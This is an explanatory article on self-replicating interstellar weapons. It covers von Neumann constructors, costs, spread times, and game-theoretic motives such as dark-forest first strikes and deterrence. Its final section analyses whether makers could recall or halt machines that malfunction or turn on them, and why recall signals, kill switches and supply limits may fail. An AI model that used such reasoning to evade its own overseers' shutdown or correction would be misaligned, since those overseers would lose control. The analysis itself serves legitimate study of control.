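# Could self-replicating weapons released into space be controlled?

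## What would a self-replicating weapon in space be?

A self-replicating weapon would be a spacecraft that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from material it finds there, and seeks out and destroys targets without further orders. It would be an armed version of the self-replicating probe, often called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann. Nobody has built either machine, but astronomers, engineers and novelists have argued about them since the 1960s, mainly because spacecraft that copy themselves could reach every star in the Galaxy even if their makers paid for only the first few.

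Self-replication also makes the machines hard to control. The sender (the civilisation, or the group within it, that releases the machines) would build only the first ones and never inspect most of the rest. Each generation, or round of copying, would start farther from home. An order sent at the speed of light would take years to reach the nearest machines and tens of thousands of years to reach the farthest. The sender would therefore have to decide nearly everything before launch, and how much it could decide depends on how the copying works.

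### The universal constructor

Von Neumann wanted to know what a machine would need in order to build another machine as complicated as itself. His answer, which Arthur Burks completed and published in 1966 after von Neumann's death, was the universal constructor: a machine that can build any other machine, itself included, given the right instructions and materials. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, divides it into four parts:

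- a builder (A), an automatic factory that turns raw material into finished parts and machines;
- a copier (B), which duplicates stored instructions;
- a controller (C), which runs the builder and the copier in the right order;
- the stored instructions (D), a full description of A, B and C.

The controller first feeds D to the builder, which follows it to make a new A, B and C. This new machine has an empty memory. The controller then feeds D to the copier, which duplicates it symbol by symbol without acting on it and places the duplicate in the new machine. The offspring then has all four parts and can repeat the process.

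The machine follows the instructions in D to build new copies of A, B and C, and separately copies D without interpreting it. D therefore doesn't have to contain its own description, which would itself need a description, and so on without end. Living cells do the same with DNA, reading it to make proteins and duplicating it in a separate process.

Blind copying also means that the copier has no information about what the instructions are for. If radiation or a faulty part alters D, the offspring inherits the change and passes it on to everything it builds. Offspring also inherit and pass on any mistake the designers left in the original D.

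Von Neumann worked out his model on a cellular automaton, a grid of simple cells that change state by fixed rules. The model showed that self-copying involves no logical contradiction, but it left out the need for ore, the effects of heat, and the wear and breakage of parts. Most of the present disagreement is about these physical limits.

### From arrival to the next launch

A probe arriving at a new star would probably not land on a planet, because planetary surfaces are too unpredictable to design for. The physicist Frank Tipler gave this reason in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), an exchange of letters in *Physics Today* that followed his claim that no other intelligent species exists. Asteroids and comets should orbit nearly every star, so Tipler's probe brakes in the outer part of the system and then moves around on solar sails, which use the pressure of starlight.

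The machine next mines its raw materials. Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, considers an asteroid that is half silicate rock and half iron, nickel and cobalt alloy. Carbon monoxide extracts the metals one at a time, because each reacts with it under different conditions: nickel at about 55 °C and ordinary pressure, iron at about 175 °C and a hundred times that pressure. Carbon-rich asteroids supply water, salts and raw materials for plastics. Some robots dig, others sort the minerals, electrochemical cells reduce oxides to metal, printers turn the metal and plastic into parts, and more robots assemble the parts into new probes. The machine then copies its instructions into the probes and launches them towards other stars. The parent can stay behind to carry out its assigned mission.

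Estimates of how long this takes vary widely. Ellery allows a few years at most. Robert Freitas published the first detailed engineering study in 1980, in which a seed factory of about 443 tons would spend 500 years growing into an industrial complex before it built any probes.

If every machine builds two copies and stays in service, the population triples each generation. After 24 generations it reaches 3²⁴, or about 282 billion machines, roughly one for every star in the Galaxy. (Ellery adds the generations together and gets 424 billion.)

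The figure of 24 rounds of copying is based on the number of machines and ignores distance. Ellery's early flights last 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, so each covers ten light years. Twenty-four such flights reach only 240 light years from home, a region that holds about 230,000 stars at the local density he uses. To go further, later machines must either fly thousands of light years at a time or keep making short hops, and crossing the whole Galaxy in ten-light-year hops takes 10,000 generations. The number of copies, the flight time and the hop length here are all illustrative, but preserving the sender's original orders through 10,000 rounds of copying is a very different task from preserving them through 24.

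### What Tipler's probe would cost

Tipler's reply in *Physics Today* also gives the best-known cost estimate for such a probe. His probe has a payload of about 1,000 tons and cruises at 30 km/s, one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. With the rockets of his day, a ship would have to weigh 10,000 times its payload at launch if it left from the outer solar system, and 100,000 times if it left from the Earth's surface. Most of that weight would be fuel for speeding up and stopping. Tipler assumed that fuel would make up most of the cost and would be priced like gasoline, which gave him a total of 3 billion to 30 billion dollars, or about 300 dollars per ton of launch weight.

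Tipler's argument depends mostly on the assumption about fuel, which in effect treats the payload, a factory that can rebuild itself from rubble, as cheap. Frank Drake, a pioneer of the radio search for alien civilisations, replied that such a mission would surely cost more than the Apollo or Space Shuttle programmes. Another correspondent, Jonathan Katz, thought the whole argument depended on machines "capable of turning rocks into rockets", for which he saw no evidence.

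At 30 km/s, a probe would take about 40,000 years to reach the nearest star. Drake said he could imagine backing a mission only if it produced results in a century or so, which would require a tenth of the speed of light. He put the energy needed at 10²² joules, about what the United States then produced in a hundred years. Tipler answered that the energy would come from thermonuclear explosions behind the ship, not from the power grid. But he estimated that this faster probe would cost 100 trillion dollars, and expected the price to drop to 100 billion over 400 years if raw materials kept getting cheaper relative to wages. The cheap probe is therefore a different machine from the fast one, which a sender with a living enemy in mind would presumably want.

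### Crossing the Galaxy

Published estimates of how long it would take to spread through the Galaxy differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), an article on Centauri Dreams, a long-running website about interstellar flight, gives both ends of the range. Brin's *Xenology* reports a figure in the middle, which Eric Jones of Los Alamos calculated for living settlers rather than machines.

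| Time | What the figure assumes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 years | ships close to the speed of light | Centauri Dreams |
| about 1 million years | probes at a tenth of the speed of light, copying in a few years | Ellery |
| 60 million years | settlers who build up industry at each stop | Brin, from Jones |
| 300 million years | Tipler's self-replicating probes | Centauri Dreams |
| 2 billion years | probes no faster than the Voyager spacecraft | Centauri Dreams |

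Tipler's figure of 300 million years is too short for the probe whose cost he estimated. At 30 km/s, that probe would take a billion years to travel 100,000 light years in a straight line. Covering that distance in 300 million years would require about 100 km/s, the speed Drake's letter attributes to Tipler.

Simulations support the general picture on a smaller scale. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013) modelled probes travelling at roughly Voyager's speed through a box of 200,000 stars. A single probe that did not copy itself needed about 10 billion years to visit them all under its own power, while self-replicating probes needed 5 to 10 million years. The box is only some 190 light years across, so these times do not apply to the whole Galaxy. The model also assumes that copying is instant and free of errors,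 and that every probe always has the current position and destination of every other probe. Nicholson and Forgan call this perfect communication unrealistic.

Even the longest time in the table is less than half the age of the Earth. A traveller moving at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026). The Fermi paradox arises because calculations suggest that alien civilisations, or at least their machines, should have spread everywhere by now, yet nobody has found any sign of them. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, traces the argument to Michael Hart in 1975 and to Tipler in 1980, who concluded that no technological species had arisen in the Galaxy before ours. Kipping also warns against treating settlers and machines alike. Settlers may pass over worlds that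 do not suit them, whereas a probe needs only raw material. The settlers' 60 million years is therefore a poor guide to how fast a weapon would spread.

### From the Berserker stories to "deadly probes"

The idea came from fiction. In January 1963 Fred Saberhagen published "Fortress Ship", the first of his Berserker stories, in the magazine *Worlds of If*. In the series, the Builders make robot warships to exterminate their enemy in a war, the Red Race. The machines do so, then exterminate the Builders too, who either never gave themselves protection or lost it through a malfunction. They then set out across the Galaxy to destroy all life. The fleet replicates through automated bases that build and repair ships, though a single ship does not usually copy itself.

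David Brin, a scientist and novelist, brought the idea into the debate over why we have found no evidence of other civilisations. *The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) surveyed the proposed explanations, including "deadly probes" that destroy other civilisations, so nobody hears from them. This explanation is now usually called the deadly probes hypothesis or the Berserker hypothesis. *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's summary of Brin's paper, also describes friendly probes that seek out other species and help them. The summary supposes, for illustration, that perhaps one civilisation in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic. Even one such civilisation would be enough, since its machines go on spreading without it.

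In *Xenology*, Brin distinguishes two versions of the idea. In Saberhagen's, a civilisation lets the machines loose by accident. In the other, which Brin credits to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, a paranoid species sends them on purpose, to wait for new radio signals and home in on the source with bombs. Brin's description of Saberhagen's version is slightly inaccurate, because the Builders meant to make and use a weapon but had not planned for the machines' next target.

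### Three cases that need separating

Writers on the subject tend to use "Berserker" for any dangerous self-replicating machine, and this runs together three situations with different causes.

A self-replicating explorer could become dangerous if its instructions changed. In a letter to *Physics Today*, Benford described how cosmic rays could alter the stored instructions over many generations, until the machines started competing for raw materials or even came home to attack. Carl Sagan and William Newman also worried that altered probes would multiply like a cancer. Nicholson and Forgan take the risk seriously but doubt that it would stop every civilisation from building probes. An explorer could also do great harm with its instructions intact. A machine sent to remake barren planets for settlement would kill anything living on a planet it wrongly classed as barren.

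In another case, the weapon works as its makers intended, as Benford's radio-hunting bombs do. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) suggests a motive for such an attack, arguing that two civilisations that meet only once, each ignorant of how the other will behave, face a version of the prisoner's dilemma that favours striking first. Better engineering would not prevent the catastrophe for the victim, because the sender intended it.

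The remaining case is a weapon that fails by attacking a bystander, fighting on after the war ends, coming under someone else's control, or turning on its makers, as in Saberhagen's stories. The question of control is mostly about this case.

Confusing these cases leads to bad arguments about safety. Ellery proposes protecting the instructions with error-correcting codes, extra stored data that lets a machine detect and repair copying mistakes, and argues that this would rule out Berserkers. The codes are a reasonable safeguard against an explorer drifting from its purpose, but they would also keep a weapon that works as designed deadly for as long as it went on copying. They help if a weapon fails because of a copying error, but if it fails because its makers described the enemy poorly, the codes preserve that description in every later machine.

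An observer could not learn much from a probe's hardware about whether it was an explorer or a weapon. A universal constructor can build any device for which it has instructions and material, so most of the difference lies in the stored instructions. A fast probe could also serve as a weapon by hitting its target without braking. Drake's letter gives a heavy probe at a tenth of the speed of light a kinetic energy of about 10²¹ joules, equal to some 240,000 megatons of TNT. Tipler's example of 1,000 tons at 30 km/s would strike with only about a tenth of a megaton, so a slow weapon would have to build something more destructive after it arrived, or push an asteroid at its target. These masses and speeds are again illustrative assumptions.

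### How near the technology is

No one has shown a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw material. Ellery is the most prominent engineer to argue that one is close. In a 2022 article he called self-replicating probes "imminent", and in 2025 he still described the technology as a near-term capability. He simplifies the problem by treating most robots as arrangements of electric motors under electronic control, and argues that a machine that could print its own motors and electronics from local material could make nearly everything else.

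Ellery's group has printed a working prototype of a direct-current motor, though with wound coils and some assembly by hand. It has also deposited molten aluminium directly on silicone plastic, and used a printed motor and gears to make two hinged panels assemble themselves. For electronics, Ellery proposes vacuum tubes, which need only a handful of materials, while microchips need an enormous industry. The group had not printed any tubes as of the 2022 article.

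In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), Peter Marinko, who has spent his career in metallurgy and industrial process engineering, thinks the hard part is mining local material and building a copy, a step that most accounts cover in a sentence. He lists four obstacles. Every method used on Earth to concentrate ore relies on gravity, water or air. Smelting needs furnaces with heat-resistant linings, and making the linings takes a furnace. The classic NASA study of 1980 assumed that a system could make 90 to 96% of its own parts, but the remaining parts are the hardest to make: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and wire insulation. Finally, nobody has kept a machine running in space for much longer than the Voyagers' roughly fifty years.

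On paper, Ellery's design answers some of these objections. Vacuum tubes avoid the need for a chip factory, and silicones, glass and ceramics can insulate wire. Readers of Marinko's article added that asteroids contain plenty of carbon compounds and ready-made nickel-iron, and that a rotating plant would create its own artificial gravity. The furnace problem looks harder to solve, since Ellery's preferred way of reducing metal oxides runs at 900 to 1,000 °C. Marinko asks for a full process flowsheet, from asteroid rock to finished machine part with nothing brought from Earth, and says he knows of no study that has one. Ageing is most serious for Tipler's cheap probe, whose flight would last 40,000 years. A flight at a tenth of the speed of light would take 40 to 100 years, which is not far beyond what the Voyagers have survived.

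Commercial interest in self-replicating spacecraft has so far gone no further than remarks. In June 2026 Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, asked online whether SpaceX should build a von Neumann probe. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, replied that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the first one. Optimus is the humanoid robot made by his car company, Tesla. The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026) presents this as a plan, but the reply it quotes includes no design, budget or date.

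A partially self-replicating version could be built much sooner. In 2021 Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein published a concept for a probe that would copy about 70% of its own mass and carry its microchips, solar cells and other circuitry from home. Relying on parts from home is a drawback for an explorer, but in a weapon it would be the most dependable limit anyone has suggested, because copying stops when the chips run out. A sender who designed the weapon to make the remaining 30% itself would be removing that limit to get the unlimited growth that makes the weapon cheap.

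## What could a sender hope to gain?

Unlimited copying saves money only if the sender needs a great many weapons. A sender that wanted to destroy one enemy on one known planet could build and aim ten missiles, with no need for copying. Any motive for releasing a self-replicating weapon therefore has to justify the copying as well as the attack. The four main candidates are striking possible rivals before they can strike, deterring attack by threatening revenge, keeping others out of territory, and destroying other people's replicators.

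In all four cases, copying mainly lets the sender cheaply cover targets whose locations it does not know. Placing one weapon at each of the roughly 230,000 stars within 240 light years would cost about 7 trillion dollars at a hundredth of Tipler's lowest price per probe, while a self-replicating weapon could cover them all for the price of the first few machines. These prices are illustrative. The saving grows quickly with distance because doubling the radius takes in roughly eight times as many stars.

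### Striking first

In a Hobbesian trap, two parties who would both prefer peace attack each other out of fear. It is named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who listed the pursuit of safety among the main causes of war. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, gives an example from 1954, when a study group of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to be a real menace.

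Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis applied the idea to first contact between civilisations in *A Game of Stars* (2018). They argue that words get their meaning from use in a shared context, so two civilisations that only exchanged signals could never understand each other. Neither could then reassure the other, and fear could push both towards attack.

Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* (2026) offers a simple way to calculate the choice. Two civilisations have found each other, and each can strike or wait. A strike that fails reveals the attacker, and the target strikes back. Suppose that extinction costs 100 points, that launching a strike costs 1, and that any strike by either side succeeds 90% of the time. (All these numbers are illustrative.) The sender's average result is then:

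| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **The sender waits** | 0 | −90 |
| **The sender strikes** | −10 | −10 |

The 10 points lost by striking are 1 for the weapon and 9 for the risk that the strike fails and the return strike succeeds. Ou's formula gives the same loss in both columns, which amounts to assuming that the sender's blow lands first. The other side faces the same table, so both do best if both wait. But a sender that waits is betting on the other side's restraint, and whether the bet is a good one depends on how likely an attack is and how well strikes work:

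| Chance that a strike succeeds | Loss from striking | Loss from waiting, 5% chance of attack | 30% chance | 70% chance | Striking is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 4.5 | 27 | 63 | 11% |
| 50% | 26 | 2.5 | 15 | 35 | 52% |
| 20% | 17 | 1 | 6 | 14 | 85% |

(Striking costs less in the bottom row than in the middle one because the return strike is also likely to fail.)

When strikes succeed 90% of the time and more than 11% of civilisations are hostile, even a peaceful civilisation does better to strike. If fewer are hostile, peaceful civilisations wait if they expect others to wait and strike if they expect others to strike, so either peace or war can sustain itself. When strikes succeed only 20% of the time, a peaceful civilisation does better to strike first only if it is almost certain to be attacked.

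Fear can also lead many parties to attack when only a few are hostile. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) model parties that lose different amounts by attacking. Suppose, again for illustration, that a party gains 10 points by catching an opponent off guard and loses 60 by being caught off guard. Attacking itself also loses each party between 0 and 50 points, with parties spread evenly across that range. The 20% whose loss from attacking is below 10 attack for gain, whatever the other side does. The risk of meeting one of them makes attacking worthwhile for everyone whose loss is below 20, so 40% attack. Fear of that larger group leads everyone whose loss is below 30 to attack, and so on until all parties do. If losses ranged up to 100 instead, the fear would stop spreading at 20% of parties, because many would find attacking worse than being attacked.

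Baliga and Sjöström also show that talking can almost remove the danger if there is little to gain from catching an opponent off guard. If Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis are right about translation, civilisations at different stars could not reduce the danger this way.

Making the weapon cheaper changes this calculation only slightly. If the strike in the first table cost nothing, the threshold would fall only from 11% to 10%, because extinction is so much worse than spending money on weapons. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, halving everyone's cost of attacking raises the share who attack in the example from 20% to 100%, but cheap manufacture would have that effect only if money was what held the parties back. If two civilisations know each other's location, the trap mostly gives them a reason to build a reliable missile rather than a self-replicating weapon.

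### The dark forest argument

Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest* extended this fear to a universe full of civilisations. In the novel, survival is every civilisation's first need, and civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter stays fixed. Nobody can verify anyone else's intentions, and a weak neighbour may become deadly in less time than it takes to exchange messages. The novel concludes that every civilisation should hide, and should destroy any other it finds.

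Ou finds a much stronger case for hiding than for destroying other civilisations. A civilisation benefits from hiding as long as some others are hostile and broadcasting makes it easier to find. Striking is safer only when strikes usually succeed.

Even then, striking first may not benefit the sender. Ou simulated a hundred civilisations whose habits spread if they survived. With a tenth of them hostile and strikes succeeding 70% of the time, striking first is the better choice under the two-party formula. In the simulation, however, the habit fell to 2% or less among the non-hostile civilisations. Strikers mostly killed civilisations that had not found them, which removed few real threats, while failed or visible strikes revealed the strikers.

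In Ou's second simulation, civilisations grew at different rates and decided for themselves whether to attack. The non-hostile ones attacked 68% of the civilisations they found that were at most a fifth of their size, 1% of their equals and none that were larger. When Ou made a strike take a hundred times as many resources, first strikes nearly stopped. The resources needed for a weapon do matter in this simulation, and self-replication would reduce them.

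Navarro and Pereau's *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* gives another reason why it matters how much an attacker must give up. It considers a newly discovered planet that many civilisations want destroyed, though each would rather another did it. As the number of such civilisations grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − c/v, where c is what a civilisation gives up to attack and v is what it gains by removing the threat. If c is a tenth of v, the chance approaches 90%; if c is a thousandth of v, it approaches 99.9%.

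*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates a strong civilisation that expects a weaker one to overtake it. If neither minded destroying the other, the strong one always attacked. If both somewhat disliked doing so, knew this about each other, and modelled each other as rational, the strong one never attacked. When each instead thought there was an even chance that the other did not mind, the strong one attacked in up to 23% of runs. The margin of error on that figure is about as large as the figure, so the result suggests that such attacks can happen, but not how often. The simulation also leaves out two of the main dangers to an attacker, because its strikes arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target completely.

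Korhonen thinks those dangers should deter any rational attacker. To escape punishment, the attacker must identify every important target, hit them all and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and no third civilisation can be both able and willing to step in. An attacker who is 95% sure of each of these conditions still faces an 18.5% chance of punishment, and at 90% the chance rises to 34%. The attacker's information will also be old. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the Galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. A weapon moving at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive 2,200 years after its target gave off the light that prompted the attack.

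Self-replication would help an attacker meet some of these conditions. Korhonen suggests that an attacker could leave automated sentinels behind to deal with survivors, but objects that they would add greatly to the cost. A weapon that built its own sentinels would avoid most of that cost, but it would not stop third parties from witnessing the attack. If, for example, the machines made the first three conditions certain but the attacker was only 90% sure that no third party would step in, the chance of punishment would still be 10%. A weapon operating around thousands of stars would also be easier for third parties to notice.

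In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) proves a theorem about how unseen third parties affect the decision to strike first. In one example, a civilisation faces a neighbour that it knows will attack. Over three time steps, it can expect to survive for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But unseen civilisations might punish a strike, reward restraint or destroy the neighbour themselves. Striking is certain to remain the better choice, whatever these civilisations are like, only if the chance that any of them acts is below 44.5%. Over two hundred further steps, the limit drops to 3.9%. Dam concludes that no case for striking first can rest on the target alone, but does not conclude that civilisations should hold back.

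Other critics doubt that the galaxy is full of hunters. Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist unseen and that something keeps them from attacking. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that collective defence prevents attacks, and predicts that cooperative networks will outlast lone aggressors. Smith, in *the dark forest hypothesis is absurd*, asks who would do the exterminating if everyone were hiding. Self-replicating weapons are one possible answer, since they could hunt in the open while their makers stayed hidden, as long as nobody traced the weapons back to their makers.

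In most of these models, a civilisation can attack only what it has already found. A self-replicating weapon would search for targets, and could wait at each star for rivals that do not yet exist. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a civilisation that might want this because it travels so close to the speed of light that a year in the Galaxy passes in under an hour on board. New rivals would seem to appear very quickly, so it might send probes to destroy them in advance. But a sender that searches everywhere will mostly kill civilisations that have never heard of it, and strikes of that kind did not benefit the attacker in Ou's first simulation.

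### Deterring attack

A threat of revenge prevents an attack only if the attacker knows about it beforehand, so a secret weapon can avenge its makers but not protect them. Korhonen's argument suggests that a sender has some deterrence without building anything, because no attacker can rule out retaliation from a target it barely understands. A secret weapon adds nothing to that deterrence.

Announcing the weapon tells others that the sender exists, and probably where. Ou's formula for hiding and broadcasting gives a rough estimate of how well the threat must deter attacks to make up for this. Suppose a hidden sender has a 2% chance of being found, and announcing the weapon raises this to 50%. The sender is now 25 times as likely to be found, so announcing makes it safer only if the threat cuts the chance that a finder attacks to less than 1/25 of what it was. If half of finders would attack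 a sender they thought unarmed, fewer than 2% must be willing to attack an armed one.

The sender could instead broadcast the threat from machines at distant stars. Listeners would then know that the weapon existed but not which planets were the sender's, so the threat would have to cover attacks on anyone, and the machines would have to work out who had attacked whom. Listeners would also have to understand the threat. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that exchanging signals cannot convey a peaceful greeting. If they are right, it is even less likely to convey a conditional threat.

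Deterrence also requires that the weapon not attack unprovoked. If the machines attack everyone they find, nobody gains anything by not attacking the sender. The sender therefore needs a force that waits, survives a surprise attack and then hits the right target, much as missile submarines are meant to do.

A small force might be enough to deter an attack. Korhonen suggests, based on estimates of what would deter the United States and Russia, that a credible threat needs to put only 1 to 10% of an attacker's civilisation at risk. A one-ton spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries about 107 megatons of energy, roughly twice the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. A few dozen hidden missiles could therefore deter a known rival that lived on planets. Self-replication would replace losses and make the force harder to wipe out, but the sender would need it only if it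 had no idea where an attack might come from.

### Keeping others out

A sender might also want to reserve a region of space for itself. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that any advanced civilisation would want resources, because it would need them whatever its ultimate goals were. Korhonen replies that a civilisation able to live in space has plenty of room and little reason to fight for an inhabited planet, and that it could gain more through trade. His argument is persuasive for a civilisation that is small compared with the space around it, but less so for one that never stops growing.

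Copying has a clear advantage over a fixed stock for guarding territory. The sender cannot know which star an intruder will pick, so it needs a machine at every one, and the number of stars rises with the cube of the distance to the border. Because the sender knows where the border is, it knows roughly how many machines it needs and could stop the copying at that number, whereas a search for unknown rivals has no natural end. It would also have good reason to stop, because each copy uses up asteroid material in the territory being guarded, and Korhonen expects asteroids to be worth more to a spacefaring civilisation than inhabited planets are.

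### Destroying other people's replicators

The remaining motive is defence against someone else's self-replicating machines. Kipping traces the idea to Stull in 1979 and to Sagan and Newman in 1983. Sagan and Newman suggested that some civilisations might build machines to prey on von Neumann probes, which would help explain why the Galaxy is not full of probes. These machines would attack probes by design, unlike predator probes, which attack other machines because their instructions have changed.

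Kipping's calculation shows why a civilisation might want such hunters. If one star in 10¹⁶ had ever launched machines that spread at a tenth of light speed, those machines would by now have filled more than 99.9% of the universe. A civilisation could lose its home system to machines from a galaxy it had never observed, even if it were at peace with all its neighbours.

A fixed number of hunters can win only if they start early. In another illustrative example, 1,000 hunters each destroy ten probes per generation, while the probes triple in number each generation. The hunters remove 10,000 probes per generation, which is enough to shrink the population if it starts below 5,000. A single probe left alone becomes 6,561 after eight generations, and hunters that start then fall further behind with each generation. Hunters that copied themselves could keep up, provided they also found their targets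 quickly enough. Of the four motives, this is the only one in which the target's growth can make copying necessary.

It is less clear that the hunters would work. Kipping cites a 2019 study by Duncan Forgan, which found that machines preying on probes generally do not meaningfully reduce the number of probes. This is strong evidence against hunters as an explanation for an empty Galaxy, but it matters less to a sender who only wants to keep probes out of its own system, which does not require fewer probes elsewhere. However, the hunters would also be self-replicating armed machines that spread from star to star, so another civilisation with the same fear would have good reason to send hunters after them.

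## Could the makers stop the machines once they had left?

Before the makers could stop such a weapon, they would have to learn that something had gone wrong. If a machine 500 light years away begins attacking the wrong targets, the news takes 500 years to reach home, and an order to stop takes another 500 years to travel back. The makers therefore cannot correct the fault in less than 1,000 years. If the faulty machine and its descendants double in number every 50 years (an illustrative rate), they double 20 times before the order arrives, and one machine becomes 1,048,576.

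The true number would probably be smaller, because the machines would run short of stars. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that a population cannot spread faster than its members can travel. Once copying outpaces travel, the population stops growing exponentially and grows in proportion to the volume of space within reach, which increases with the cube of time. At a tenth of the speed of light, the faulty machine's descendants could get at most 100 light years away in 1,000 years. A sphere of that radius holds about 17,000 stars at the local density Ellery uses. With one machine per star, the doubling would end after roughly 600 years, and there would be about 17,000 faulty machines when the order arrived.

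Slower copying would help far more. If each doubling took 500 years, the time Freitas allowed in 1980 for a seed factory to grow, the machines would double only twice during the delay, and there would be four when the order arrived.

### Whether a recall order can catch up

A sender might also want to call back the whole force, including the machines still spreading outward. Suppose the front moves at speed v and the sender transmits a recall order T years after launch. After t years the front has travelled a distance v × t. The order, moving at the speed of light c, has travelled for only t − T years and has covered c × (t − T). It reaches the front when the two distances are equal, which gives

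t = T / (1 − v/c)

The order always catches up eventually, because nothing in the front moves as fast as light, but the wait depends heavily on the front's speed. (The delays before sending are illustrative.)

| Order sent | Front at 0.1c: caught after | Distance from home | Front at 0.99c: caught after | Distance from home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years after launch | 111 years | 11 light years | 10,000 years | 9,900 light years |
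| 1,000 years after launch | 1,111 years | 111 light years | 100,000 years | 99,000 light years |

A sender that waits for evidence of a fault does worse. Suppose a fault appears in the leading machines when they are 500 light years away. If they travel at a tenth of light speed, the fault appears 5,000 years after launch, the news reaches the sender 500 years later, and a recall order sent at once catches them 6,111 years after launch, at 611 light years. At 0.99c, the fault appears after 505 years and the news arrives after 1,005, but the order does not catch the machines until about 100,500 years after launch, when they have travelled roughly the width of the Galaxy.

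Those figures for the fast front assume that it never pauses, but the machines have to stop to copy themselves. If they fly at 0.99c and spend 50 years copying after every ten light years, they advance at an average of 0.17c, and an order sent 100 years after they leave reaches them about 120 years after they leave. A recall is therefore hopeless mainly against machines that copy very quickly or fly very long distances between stops.

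Sending other machines after the weapon would work less well than sending a signal. The same formula applies, with the pursuers' speed in place of c, so pursuers no faster than the weapon never reach the front. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argues that a predator probe has to catch other probes during their stops, because they are hard to catch between stars, but a predator that copies itself also has to stop. A predator that stopped less often might overtake the probes in one direction while the rest kept spreading in the others.

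A recall order may not stop a machine. The machine's receiver must be working and pointed the right way, and the signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the sender needs either a very powerful transmitter or machines that relay the message. The machine's instructions for obeying recall orders must also have been copied correctly in every generation, and a fault that makes it attack the wrong targets could well have damaged those instructions too. The machine must also be able to tell a real order from a forged one.

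Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, takes it for granted that the makers could stop their machines. He describes a slow expansion by ten-kilogram probes that occupy between a million and a billion sites within a few million years, and states that "the launching civilization retains termination authority on each node". His calculation covers energy and travel time but leaves out signal delay. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the probes are slow enough for a signal to catch, and an order sent 100 years after launch would reach the front about a year later. But after three million years the outermost probes could be 30,000 light years away, and learning of a fault there and stopping it would take 60,000 years.

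### Machines that stop when the signal stops

The sender could instead make the machines depend on a continuous signal from home. Freitas and Merkle cite the rules of BattleBots, a televised contest between fighting robots, which require a robot's motors and weapons to lose power within one second after its remote control stops transmitting. They also describe a "broadcast architecture", in which the machines carry no stored description of themselves and can build copies only while someone transmits the instructions.

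Neither arrangement shortens the delay. A machine 500 light years away would still go on for 500 years after the transmitter stopped. The advantage over a recall system is that a machine with a broken receiver would stop rather than carry on. The broadcast version also needs a machine that cannot record what it receives, because a single recording would put the instructions on board, as in von Neumann's original design. Ending the broadcast would stop only the copying, so machines already built could go on fighting.

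The disadvantages are serious for a weapon. An enemy could disable the entire force by destroying one transmitter. The weapon would shut down soon after its makers died, so it could not avenge them and would lose much of its value as a deterrent. A transmitter strong enough for machines to pick up across thousands of light years would also show every other civilisation where the sender lived. A sender worried mainly about accidents might accept these disadvantages, but one that built the weapon because it feared attack probably would not.

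### Withholding materials

Early plans for self-replicating factories on the Moon and planets assumed close supervision. Von Tiesenhausen's *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982), a NASA memorandum, describes a level of control above the individual factories that stops growth at the planned capacity and reprograms any factory with copying errors. Such supervision is possible when all the factories stand in one field and share a power supply.

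The most detailed set of safeguards also comes from a lunar project. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), Ellery and Eiben proposed six safeguards for machines that would build copies of themselves from lunar rock. They borrowed the idea of layered defences from the Royal Navy, which learned in the Falklands conflict to protect its ships with aircraft, missiles of two different ranges and close-in guns. The last column below gives an assessment of how well each safeguard would work in an interstellar weapon.

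| Safeguard | What it would prevent on the Moon | At another star |
|---|---|---|
| A central factory builds every machine | Any copying outside the factory | The factory would have to travel and copy itself |
| Earth supplies all sodium and chlorine | Copying after Earth ends the shipments | Machines could extract salts from asteroids |
| A lunar depot supplies tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium | Copying after the depot closes | Machines could mine the metals themselves |
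| The machines' neural networks have fixed connections | Learning new behaviour | Still possible |
| Machines can receive messages but not send them to each other | Pooling their computing power | Still possible, but rules out relaying a recall order |
| Error-correcting codes protect the instructions | Inherited copying errors | Still possible |

Ellery and Eiben themselves reject the central factory as impractical, because it would give up most of the growth that makes self-replication attractive. They rely mainly on the two supply restrictions, which they call kill switches, and on the codes.

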